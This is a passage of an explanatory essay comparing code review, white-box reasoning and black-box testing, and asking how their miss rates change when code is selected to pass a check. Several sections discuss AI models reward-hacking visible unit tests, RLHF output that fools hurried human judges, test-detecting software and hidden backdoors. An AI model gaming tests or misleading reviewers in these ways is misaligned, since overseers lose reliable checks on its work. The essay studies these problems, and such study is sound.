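# How well human methods of checking code hold up against programs optimized to pass the check

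## Three ways to check a program, and an author trained to pass the check

People usually check a program before relying on it. Programmers read one another's code, testers run the program on sample inputs, and in some fields engineers prove mathematically that the code does what it should. Researchers have compared such checks in experiments since the 1970s, mostly on programs with accidental faults. Language models, AI systems that generate text, now write programs, and developers often train them by rewarding code that passes a check. A check that catches most accidental faults may do much worse on code that a person or a training process has selected to pass it, and how much worse probably depends on the kind of check.

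A *specification* is a statement of what a program is supposed to do. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), for the entry-level exam of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), defines the other basic terms. A person makes an error, the error produces a defect in the program's text (also called a *fault* or bug), and the defect may cause a *failure* when the code runs. Some faults cause a failure every time the faulty code runs, some only in particular circumstances, and some never. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault "dormant" when it is not currently doing any damage.

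### The three methods on one function

Suppose a shop gives 10 percent off any order of $100 or more, and all orders come in whole dollars. A programmer writes:

```
def amount_due(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.90
    return total
```

The comparison should be `>=`. As written, the discount starts at 101. The fault is the missing `=`, and the failure occurs when a customer with a $100 order pays $100 instead of $90. Every other order is priced correctly, so the fault stays dormant until someone spends exactly $100.

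*Inspection* means that a person reads the source code looking for faults, with or without a checklist. A reviewer whose checklist mentions limits might stop at the `>` and go back to the specification. Another reviewer might not, because the line looks normal and "over 100" is easy to confuse with "100 or more". Some authors use the term more narrowly. ISTQB reserves it for the most formal type of review, in which the team collects metrics and the author cannot lead the review. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, treats an inspection as a management procedure with entry and exit criteria, and complains that teams often adopt it without choosing a technique for the reading itself.

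*White-box reasoning* means using the source code to work out what the program must do. One way to do it is *stepwise abstraction*. The reader writes down what each small piece of code computes, combines these statements into a description of the whole, and compares that description with the specification. For an order of *t* dollars, the code gives

- 0.9*t* if *t* > 100, and *t* if *t* ≤ 100,

while the specification requires

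- 0.9*t* if *t* ≥ 100, and *t* if *t* < 100.

The two disagree at *t* = 100 and nowhere else. Someone trying to prove the function correct would get stuck at the same value.

White-box reasoning also includes *structural testing*, in which the tester picks tests that execute a set share of the code. Orders of $50 and $150 together run every statement and take both branches of the `if`, which is full coverage by two common measures, but both answers are right and the tests miss the fault. ISTQB warns that running a faulty statement may not expose the fault, for instance when a division fails only for a denominator of zero. Structural testing also has trouble with omissions. If the specification had promised free delivery above $200 and the programmer forgot it, there would be no line of code to cover.

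In *black-box testing*, the tester chooses inputs without looking at the code, runs the program and compares the outputs with the specification. A standard method is to divide the inputs into groups, within which the program should treat all inputs alike (here, below 100, and 100 or above), and to test the values on either side of each boundary. Here those values are 99 and 100, and the test at 100 fails. The method works because developers often put boundaries in slightly the wrong place. A tester who drew ten different totals at random from 1 to 1,000 would have a 1 percent chance of finding the fault.

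Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, point out that a person can provoke a failure and then overlook it in the output. An experiment on a method therefore always measures both the method and the people using it.

All three methods check a program against its specification, which can itself be wrong. If the shop's owner wanted the discount to start at $100 and an analyst wrote "over $100", the code above would match the specification and still overcharge a customer who spent exactly $100. Avižienis and colleagues also count this as a failure, and note that people may recognize it as one only from its consequences.

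### How studies label the methods

The literature does not use these names consistently, especially "white box". Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, apply it to structural testing with a target of 100 percent statement coverage, and put the derivation of a program's function under "code reading". Runeson and Andrews, in *Detection or isolation of defects?*, also use "white-box testing" to mean running test cases, and compare it with inspection. The two activities give different results on the discount function, where deriving the function exposes the fault and full coverage misses it. A poor result for "white-box testing" is therefore weak evidence about white-box reasoning in general.

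Stepwise abstraction combines reading with reasoning. When people who use it do well, the experiment alone cannot show whether it helped them to look at the code or to write down what it computes.

Security engineers give "white-box" and "black-box" yet another meaning. In the magazine acmqueue, attackers in a white-box review can see code and design documents, while those in a black-box review have only what an ordinary user has. The table covers these usages and those of three other experiments that Lott and Rombach survey, by Hetzel (1976), Myers (1978), and Kamsties and Lott (1995).

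| Label | Who uses it | What people do | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplined reading; code reading | Hetzel; Basili and Selby; Kamsties and Lott | Derive a description from the code and compare it with the specification | Inspection and white-box reasoning together |
| Walkthrough/inspection; code inspection | Myers; Runeson and Andrews | Read the code without running it | Inspection |
| Structural or white-box testing | Basili and Selby; Kamsties and Lott; Runeson and Andrews | Choose tests from the code and run them | White-box reasoning (structural testing) |
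| Structural testing | Myers | Test with the source code at hand, with no coverage target | White-box reasoning, loosely |
| Mixed testing | Hetzel | Test from the specification, aiming also to execute every statement | Black-box and structural testing together |
| Functional, specification or black-box testing | Hetzel; Myers; Basili and Selby; Kamsties and Lott | Choose tests from the specification and run them | Black-box testing |
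| White-box or black-box review | acmqueue | Attack a system with or without inside information | None; the label gives the reviewer's access |

### Accidents, planted flaws and selection

Most faults are *ordinary faults*, which are mistakes that someone made unintentionally or copies of such mistakes that an experimenter put into a program. The copies count as ordinary because the experimenter is trying to imitate normal errors, not to make them hard to find. Basili and Selby, for example, used both faults made by the original programmers and seeded ones, chosen to represent what commonly goes wrong in software.

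A *planted flaw* is one that a person adds on purpose and tries to hide from reviewers. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault malicious if someone introduces it to cause harm once the system is in use, as with a hidden way in. They distinguish these from deliberate faults without malice, where a developer knowingly accepts a bad trade-off, perhaps for speed or cost. Those are not planted flaws, because the developer is not trying to fool a reviewer.

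A training process fits neither description. In reinforcement learning, a model produces programs, an automatic procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce programs like those that scored well. Developers like to use unit tests (small automatic tests of one piece of code) for scoring because they take little compute and give the same result every time. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) notes that models can exploit these tests when developers have not designed them robustly.

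The discount function shows how this can go wrong without anyone intending it. Suppose the score depends on the two border tests from before, 99 and 100. The correct comparison, `total >= 100`, passes both. So does `total == 100`, which gives the discount on orders of exactly $100 and denies it on every larger one. (ISTQB uses almost the same mistake to argue for testing a third value next to each border, which here would be 101.) Both programs earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't steer training toward the correct one. If the wrong one were easier for the model to produce, training would favor it.

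Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out the same problem for human judges. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models on people's ratings. They distinguish three quantities:

- *R\**, whether the output is actually correct;
- *R*^human, whether a person with limited time judges it correct;
- *R*^train, the cheap automatic stand-in for human judgment that the training algorithm really optimizes.

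People in a hurry take shortcuts and miss subtle errors, and a stand-in that imitates their ratings picks up the same weaknesses. Training pushes *R*^train up, and output that exploits those weaknesses is one way to raise it. *R*^human may then rise as well, while *R\** stays where it was. In that case, the model's code looks right to people more often without being correct more often. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less accurate once someone optimizes for it. It can happen even if the model has no plan and doesn't represent the reviewer at all. Wen and colleagues distinguish this unintended kind of misleading output from experiments in which researchers instruct or train a model to deceive, and they doubt that findings about deliberate deception apply to the unintended kind.

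An *optimized author* is a person, model or training process whose code is selected for passing a given check, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The term covers both someone who plants a flaw and revises it until colleagues no longer notice it and a training run that its developers set up in good faith.

### Miss rate and degradation

A method's *miss rate* is the share of faulty programs that it lets through:

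*M* = faulty programs passed ÷ all faulty programs checked.

Some experiments count individual faults instead of programs, which gives a different number for the same work. Wen and colleagues call the miss rate a "false positive rate", where "positive" means that the judge approved the program. This may confuse software engineers, who usually use "false positive" to mean a false alarm about good code. The miss rate doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected every program would have a miss rate of zero.

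*Degradation* is the rise in the miss rate when the work of an optimized author replaces ordinary faults:

*D* = *M*(optimized) − *M*(ordinary).

A method that misses 30 percent of faults in ordinary programs and 50 percent in optimized ones has a degradation of 20 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the programs are otherwise similar, because longer programs or harder problems would also raise the miss rate. Wen and colleagues guard against this by comparing miss rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

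The method that does best on ordinary faults may not do best against programs optimized to pass it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and method A misses 20 percent of the faulty ones while method B misses 40 percent. An author then discards every program that A rejects. If A raises no false alarms, 800 correct programs remain, along with the 40 faulty ones that A missed. A second run of A misses all 40. If B's misses are unrelated to A's, B still misses only 40 percent of them, or 16. A's miss rate has risen from 20 to 100 percent, a degradation of 80 points, while B's has not changed.

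Real cases are less clear-cut than this example. B may share many of A's blind spots, in which case it becomes less reliable too. A second human reader would not read exactly as the first did, and so would catch some of the 40. But training can also move the model toward new programs that pass, not just filter a fixed set. The example still suggests why researchers value a *held-out test*, one that the author could not see or train on.

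Another reason to expect trouble is that the checks rely on the mistakes human developers tend to make. Boundary tests are efficient because developers often get boundaries wrong, and reviewers' checklists come largely from past defects. ISTQB already warns that checklist items lose their value as developers learn to avoid the errors on them, and that repeating the same tests finds fewer new defects over time. Training an author to pass the check speeds this up, because it first removes the familiar faults that the check penalizes.

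Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, adds that even a language model's faulty code tends to look plausible, because the model builds its output from likely continuations. Human programmers make many kinds of mistakes, from slips of attention to misread requirements, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a fair chance of spotting them. Spinellis also expects people to trust automated suggestions too readily. This seems right, but it rests on general psychology and on how models generate text, without measured miss rates for code review. It also applies to any code from a language model, including models that nobody trained against a check.

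### What different kinds of evidence can show

Very little research measures degradation directly, so most of the evidence bears on one part of it. Theory can establish what a check guarantees for every possible program, including hostile ones, as long as its assumptions hold. Controlled experiments on ordinary faults randomly assign people and programs to methods, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the method. Lott and Rombach describe the drawbacks of that control: the programs are small, the subjects are often students, and the findings may not hold for professionals working on large systems. These experiments measure *M*(ordinary) but don't measure the other term. Studies of what reviewers overlook help explain why they miss faults and suggest which kinds of faults selection would push an author toward.

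A few experiments measure *M*(optimized) for human authors by having people hide flaws for reviewers to find. When researchers train a model against a check, they can compare how the same kind of reviewer does on the same tasks before and after training, which is the closest anyone comes to observing *D*. Trials that give reviewers an AI assistant or a clearer specification test whether that help lowers the miss rate, but only for the faults used in the trial.

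A *machine-checked proof* shows that a program meets a formal specification, and a small trusted program verifies the proof. Software with such a proof is most informative when it fails, because the cause is usually something the proof did not cover. Incidents and the records of working software teams involve real code and real stakes, but the miss rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many flaws got through and were never found.

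## What theory says each kind of check can guarantee

Black-box testing has the simplest guarantee, provided that the tester picks the inputs at random. Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of its inputs. A single random test misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The faulty discount function fails on one of the totals from $1 to $1,000, so *p* is 0.001 if every total is equally common. With 2,995 random tests, the chance of missing the fault is just under 5 percent. If a program passes about 3,000 random tests without a failure, testers have 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.001, meaning that a program with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in twenty. The number of tests needed for this confidence is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so a rate below 0.000001 takes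 about 3 million tests.

The formula holds regardless of who wrote the program or why, as long as the test inputs occur as often as they would in real use, the author cannot foresee them, and the program cannot tell a test from real use. Someone must also recognize a wrong output. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, point out that most programs have no automatic "oracle" to judge their outputs, which makes millions of tests impractical.

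The condition that tests reflect real use can fail without any bad intent. If shoppers like round numbers and one order in 50 comes to exactly $100, the discount function fails on 2 percent of real orders, 20 times the rate estimated from evenly spread tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a reliability measurement applies to a program in one environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another.

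An optimized author mainly violates the condition about foresight. If training rewards a program for passing a known set of tests, the formula no longer applies to those tests, because they were used to select the program. The version of the discount function that checked for `total == 100` was certain to pass its two tests and was wrong on every larger order. AI models trained on visible tests have produced programs like this.

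With fresh random tests, the formula holds again for any one program, but not for an author who can keep submitting programs. Suppose an author submits 100 programs that each fail on one in 1,000 inputs, and the tester runs 2,995 new tests on each. About five will pass. Another 2,995 new tests on each of those five would probably eliminate them all, provided the author couldn't submit replacements.

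The other two conditions matter more when the author is hostile. Volkswagen's engine software recognized emissions tests and behaved differently during them. A planted flaw may respond to a single input that only its author knows. The failure rate in ordinary use is then practically zero, and random tests will correctly show that it is low, but that rate doesn't measure the danger from someone who chooses the input.

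### Very low failure rates

Random testing also becomes too slow when the required failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see a failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and they expect the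 problem to be harder if it doesn't.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free test should lead an observer to believe. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure in *t*₀ hours, the probability of no failure in the next *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours must more or less believe the program is that reliable before the test starts.

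Engineers have also looked for grounds for such a belief in the record of debugging, since programs fail less often as people repair them. But the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs take longer and help less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program that failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last fault alone would take testers about 340,000 years.

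A developer's track record doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded on all *n* past projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves an 8 percent chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the next project resembles the past ones. A record from projects with ordinary faults is probably a poor guide to an author since trained to pass the checks.

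The most promising idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one run in a million, two or more will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

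Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so even teams that never talk to each other tend to fail on the same ones. The same probably holds for checks, which is a reason to doubt that a second reviewer's misses will be unrelated to the first's. Testing for independence directly is no easier than testing the system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures even though their true rate was 1,000 times higher than independence implied.

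According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing is practical for more modest reliability goals. For example, if a program runs in a millisecond and a computer can judge its output, 3 million tests take less than an hour.

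### Dividing the inputs into groups

Testers usually prefer to divide the inputs into groups and try some from each, which seems less wasteful than drawing them blindly. Hamlet and Taylor compared this *partition testing* with random testing. If group *i* has failure rate *p*ᵢ and gets *n*ᵢ tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − *p*₂)^*n*₂ × …,

compared with 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for random testing with the same total number.

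Hamlet and Taylor started from a simulation by Duran and Ntafos that divided a program's inputs into 25 groups. For each group, there was a 2 percent chance that the program would fail on nearly all of the inputs. Otherwise, it failed on less than 5 percent of them. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests with one in each group. When Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of groups, the tests per group and the failure rates, random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective as testing by group. The simulated programs failed on around 4 percent of inputs, which Hamlet and Taylor admit is much more than anyone should expect of released software.

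They then built models in which random tests seldom reached the groups with high failure rates. Partition testing now had a larger advantage, though it still wasn't always better. One model had 24 such groups and a single large one. Partition testing was clearly better if each small group had at least a 1 percent chance of failing on every input, but random testing did better if the chance was 0.1 percent. It made little difference whether the inputs within a group behaved alike, though testers had thought this essential. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitioning helps when the tester already suspects where the failures are. They recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on areas such as code by the least experienced programmer or code that a developer feels uneasy about.

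Partition testing is also weak evidence that a program works. If a program passes one test in each of 100 groups of inputs, we can be highly confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes 4.6 million random tests.

*STADS* (2018), which models software testing on the discovery of new species, notes that several authors later found conditions under which partition testing is generally more effective than random testing. For example, if each group gets tests in proportion to its share of the inputs, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are.

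Proportional tests keep their small advantage over random testing even if an optimized author chooses where the program will fail. Suspicion testing does not, because it relies on knowing where programmers tend to go wrong. If selection has removed the failures from the suspicious places, the extra tests there are wasted, and the rest of the program gets fewer tests than random testing would give it.

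### Checking each answer instead of the program

A user who cares about one answer may not need to know whether the program is right in general. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed the theory of *result checking*, in which a second program checks each answer as it arrives. With high probability, this checker must accept if the first program is correct on all inputs and reject if the answer being checked is wrong. These requirements apply to every possible program, including one that its author designed to deceive.

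Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but checking them only takes multiplication. A program can sometimes make checking easier by supplying extra evidence. Suppose it reports that the points of a network can be split into two sets so that every link runs from one set to the other. If it also lists the sets, the user only has to check each link.

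Freivalds' algorithm, from 1977, checks the product of two matrices, or square tables of numbers. Suppose a program receives *A* and *B* and returns *C* as their product:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The last entry is wrong and should be 50. The checker picks a vector *r* by flipping a coin for each component, which is 0 or 1. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is the true product, the two sides always agree. Here the four equally likely vectors give:

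| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The check misses the error half the time, and it misses any wrong product, of any size, at most half the time. If an entry in some column is wrong and the coin flips for the other columns are held fixed, switching this column's component of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides in the entry's row, so at most one of the two values can make the sides agree.

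Each extra round with new coin flips at least halves the chance of missing an error, so 20 rounds bring it below one in a million. Checking the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers with 20 rounds takes at most 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the textbook method takes a billion.

The probability in Freivalds' check comes from the checker's coin flips, whereas in the random-testing formula it came from the inputs, which is why their source mattered so much. After *k* rounds, the miss rate is at most 1/2^*k* for both accidental and deliberate errors, so degradation can't exceed that. The guarantee requires that nobody can predict the coin flips when the program produces *C*. If the checker always used (1, 0), it would miss every error confined to the second column.

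Wasserman and Blum argue in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* for building such checkers into working software. They suggest generating the random bits in advance and storing them for systems that must respond quickly. If the program's author were optimized to pass the check, those bits would have to stay secret.

Result checking examines only the answer, so a program could return a correct matrix product, delete the user's files, and still pass. Many jobs, such as laying out a web page or deciding which emails are urgent, have no quick test for a right answer. And when a checker rejects an answer, the user still doesn't have the right one.

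### Analysis and proof

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, rules out a tool that could correctly report, for every program and specification, whether the two match. The theorem covers properties of what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

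The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program computes squares. For any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a new program that first runs *a* on *i*, then takes a number and returns its square. The new program computes squares if and only if *a* eventually stops on *i*. The tool could therefore determine whether *a* stops on *i*, which Alan Turing had already proved no algorithm can do for all programs. The same argument works for other properties of behavior.

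The theorem is about a single method that works for every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular case, and the first section did so for the discount function by comparing two formulas. It also leaves room for several kinds of automatic analysis:

- A tool can check the text of a program against strict rules, as type checkers do, and reject some programs that would have worked.
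- It can search for many common bugs and accept that it will miss others.
- It can examine every state of a program that has only finitely many.

If a tool misses some bugs, an author optimized to pass its check can exploit those gaps. A tool that rejects every program it can't verify prevents this, but it also frustrates honest programmers by rejecting some correct code.

Developers can take the second approach further and require the author to supply a proof that the program meets its specification. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows from the steps before it, not find the proof itself. If the proof is missing or has a gap, the checker rejects the program, even if the program is correct. Unless the author exploits a flaw in the checker, a program that passes must meet its specification, so selecting programs for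 passing does no harm.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that people and tools make mistakes in proofs, though they expected better techniques to greatly reduce these mistakes. A more fundamental problem, they thought, was that a proof concerns a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. They believed that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any. Programmers have since completed machine-checked proofs of substantial programs.

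*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. No amount of reading the source can therefore establish that the running program is trustworthy.

### Optimizing against an imperfect score

No comparable theory exists for inspection. A reviewer's chance of missing a fault depends on attention, knowledge and time, and researchers can only measure it. But a reviewer's approval is an imperfect score, and there is some work on what happens when training optimizes for such scores.

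In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, the AI models used in place of human ratings in RLHF. Because human ratings are expensive, they treated one large reward model's ratings as the true scores. They trained smaller models to predict those ratings, then optimized a text generator to score well on the smaller models. As optimization continued, the generator's score from the large model rose, peaked and then fell, while its score from the smaller models kept rising.

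They fitted simple curves to the results. Let *d* measure how far the generator's output has moved from where it started (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). When the generator wrote many answers and kept the one that the imitation rated highest, the gain in the true score was about

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the imitation. For small *d* the first term dominates and the score rises, but past *d* = *α*/2*β* it falls. With reinforcement learning, log *d* replaced *d* inside the parentheses. Larger imitations, and ones trained on more ratings, held up better.

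The generator wrote ordinary text, not programs, and the "true" judge was itself a model, so these curves can't be used to predict a code reviewer's miss rate. But they suggest that how much a check degrades depends on the amount of optimization against it. The degradation probably grows with more optimization, so a check that works under light selection may fail under heavier selection.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) later tried to prevent the fall by using several imitations at once and optimizing against cautious combinations of their scores, such as the lowest. This practically eliminated the fall when the generator picked its best answer from many. With reinforcement learning, it worked when combined with a small penalty for moving far from the starting point.

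*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less optimistic results. Combining reward models also helped, especially when the models had been separate since the earliest stage of training, but some exploits still worked because all the models made the same mistakes.

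## Experiments that compared reading and testing on ordinary faults

In a typical experiment on reading and testing, people use an assigned method to check a small program with known faults, then report what they find. Researchers therefore calculate the miss rate per fault, not per program. The ranking of the methods varies between experiments, but subjects have usually missed at least half of the faults.

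### Two early experiments

Hetzel (1976) had 39 graduate students and professionals, who averaged over three years of programming experience, look for faults in three programs of 64 to 170 statements. Each person used a different method on each program: "disciplined reading", in which people compared their own description of the code with the specification; functional (black-box) testing; and a mix of functional and structural testing. Hetzel paid them between $75 and $200, depending on how well they did.

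The readers did worse than the testers, and the two kinds of testing performed about equally well. Lott and Rombach add that results depended more on which program was checked than on which method was used. The best performers did two to three times as well as the worst.

Myers (1978) reported a larger experiment in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*. Fifty-nine experienced professionals, all IBM employees taking a course, checked a 63-statement program that arranged text into lines and contained 15 faults. Sixteen tested it from the specification, 16 tested it with the source code at hand, and 27 inspected the code in teams of three.

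Myers found no statistically significant difference in how many faults the three groups found. Inspection took the most time per fault. On average, people found only a third of the faults, and they mostly tried normal inputs and neglected unusual ones. Myers did not assign people to groups at random. Lott and Rombach report that the inspectors knew the programming language best on average, and they also worked in threes. They still did not find significantly more faults, which counts against inspection.

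### Seventy-four people and 34 faults

Basili and Selby ran their experiment in three rounds. The first, in 1982, used 29 students at the University of Maryland, and the second, in 1983, used 13. The third, in 1984, used 32 professionals from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation. They wrote ground software for satellites and had ten years of experience on average.

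There were four programs, the longest of which had 365 lines:

- a text formatter with nine faults, descended from the same example that Myers used;
- a program that plotted points on a grid, with six;
- a set of routines for handling lists, with seven;
- a program that maintained a database of references, with twelve, which Hetzel had also used.

The original programmers made all the faults in the list and database programs. In the list program, for instance, the routine for reversing a list copies the last item over the first without saving the first, so 1, 2, 3 comes back as 3, 2, 3. The other two programs had a mix of original and seeded faults.

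Each person checked three of the programs, using a different method on each, so the researchers could separate a person's skill from the effect of the method. Everyone in a round checked the same program on the same day, so nobody could pass tips to people who hadn't seen it yet.

The readers used stepwise abstraction. The functional testers divided the inputs into groups and tested the boundaries. The structural testers wrote tests to execute every statement and received the specification only when they had to judge the outputs. None of the code had comments, which Basili and Selby call the worst case for readers.

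Among the professionals, the readers found 16.0 percentage points more of a program's faults than the average for the two groups of testers (95 percent confidence interval 9.9 to 22.1). Functional testers found 11.2 points more than structural testers (4.1 to 18.3). Reading was therefore about 10 points ahead of functional testing and 22 points ahead of structural testing. The three methods took about the same total time, so the readers also found more faults per hour. Most of the professionals had mainly used functional testing before, and they still thought it was the most effective of the three.

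NASA's own report on the work, *A comparison of software verification techniques* (1985), concluded that code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost. The students' results were less favorable to reading. In 1982, readers and functional testers did about equally well, and the percentage of faults that structural testers found was 13.2 points below the average of the other two groups. The 1983 results, from only 13 students, showed no significant difference among the methods.

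The most experienced professionals found more faults than the others, but Basili and Selby saw little sign that experience helped with one method more than another. The students also worked in a different programming language from the professionals and on a partly different set of programs, so experience may not explain the differences between the two groups' results.

The professionals' result also contradicts Hetzel's. Basili and Selby say this is because Hetzel and Myers studied other ways of reading. That seems fair for Myers, whose teams inspected the code informally. It is less convincing for Hetzel, because his disciplined reading, as Lott and Rombach describe it, is nearly identical to stepwise abstraction. Differences in the people, their training or the faults may explain more, but nobody has isolated the cause.

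### Failures that testers exposed and overlooked

A tester can miss a fault because none of their inputs triggers a failure or because they overlook the failure. For example, a tester who runs a list-reversing program on 1, 2, 3 and gets 3, 2, 3 has exposed a fault, but may notice only that the result begins with 3 and move on.

Basili and Selby could measure both kinds of loss because their test software saved every input without the testers' knowledge. On average, the tests exposed about two thirds of a program's faults, and the testers reported about 70 percent of those. Out of 100 faults, the tests would leave about 32 hidden, and the testers would overlook about 20 more and report 48. Hetzel's subjects noticed only about half of the visible failures.

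The tests ran 97 percent of the statements on average, and testers who reached higher coverage did not find more faults.

Structural testers found fewer faults than functional testers among both the 1982 students and the professionals, but for different reasons. Among the students, functional tests exposed 20 percentage points more of the faults than structural tests, and the two groups noticed about the same share of the faults their tests exposed. Among the professionals, both kinds of tests exposed about the same number of faults, but functional testers noticed 18.5 points more of them. This may be because the functional testers had studied the specification while designing their tests, whereas the structural testers first saw it after they had the test outputs.

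If the tester writes down the right answer before running the test and has a computer compare it with the program's output, nobody can overlook a failure, though someone still has to work out the right answer for every test. The unit tests that developers use to train AI models work this way, so they miss faults when no test triggers a failure or when an expected answer is wrong.

After each session, Basili and Selby also asked the professionals what percentage of the faults they thought they had found. The correlation between these estimates and the true percentages was 0.79 for readers and 0.57 for structural testers, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Functional testers' estimates had no detectable relationship to their results.

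A reader's feeling of having finished was some guide to how many faults remained, and so to when to stop checking, while a functional tester's was worth very little. However, a high correlation doesn't mean that the readers' estimates were right, because it would be the same if every reader overestimated by 20 points.

### Replications with different winners

Kamsties and Lott (1995) repeated the comparison with 50 students in Germany, in two rounds, and added the task of locating the fault behind each failure. They also made the methods stricter. Structural testers had to cover conditions and loops as well as branches. Readers had to hand in their own description of the program before they could see the official specification.

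This time, the three methods did not differ significantly in the share of failures people observed, which was again about half. Functional testers were the fastest overall. Readers took a long time to find discrepancies but then needed very little more time to locate the faults. In the second round, structural testers located fewer faults than the others.

Finding no significant difference between methods is weak evidence that they are equal. Lott and Rombach say it means only that any difference was too small for the analysis to detect. The evidence is especially weak when groups are small. Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues report in *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques* that attendance in the second round fell from 23 students on the first day to 15 on the third.

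Roper, Wood and Miller ran another replication in 1997. Researchers in Spain then adapted materials from both groups for a longer series of experiments, which Juristo and Vegas began to report in *Functional Testing, Structural Testing, and Code Reading* (2003). Their first experiment used 196 students, and no method did best on every program and fault. The second used 46 students. According to Vallespir and colleagues, the readers did worse than both kinds of testers on every type of fault, and the two kinds of testers did equally well.

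*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) combined eight runs of the experiment, with 455 students at four universities in Spain and Uruguay. Two of the universities left out reading for lack of time. Functional and structural testing again did equally well, and both did better than reading. Readers' success varied a lot from program to program.

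This is the largest body of data on the question, but the scoring favored the testers. They received credit for a fault if they wrote a test that would expose it, whether or not they noticed the failure. Testers at the Uruguayan university had no computers and never ran their tests. Readers received credit only for faults they reported. By the testers' standard, readers would score 100 percent, since every fault is in the code they were given. If testers overlook 30 percent of the failures they expose, as Basili and Selby's testers did, then testers whose tests expose 70 percent of the faults would report only 49 percent.

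The right scoring depends on how a team checks its test outputs. If a computer will compare the outputs with correct answers, counting exposed faults makes sense. If people will judge the outputs, the 2012 results overstate what testing would catch, and reading may be only slightly worse than testing, or no worse at all.

### One experiment run three times

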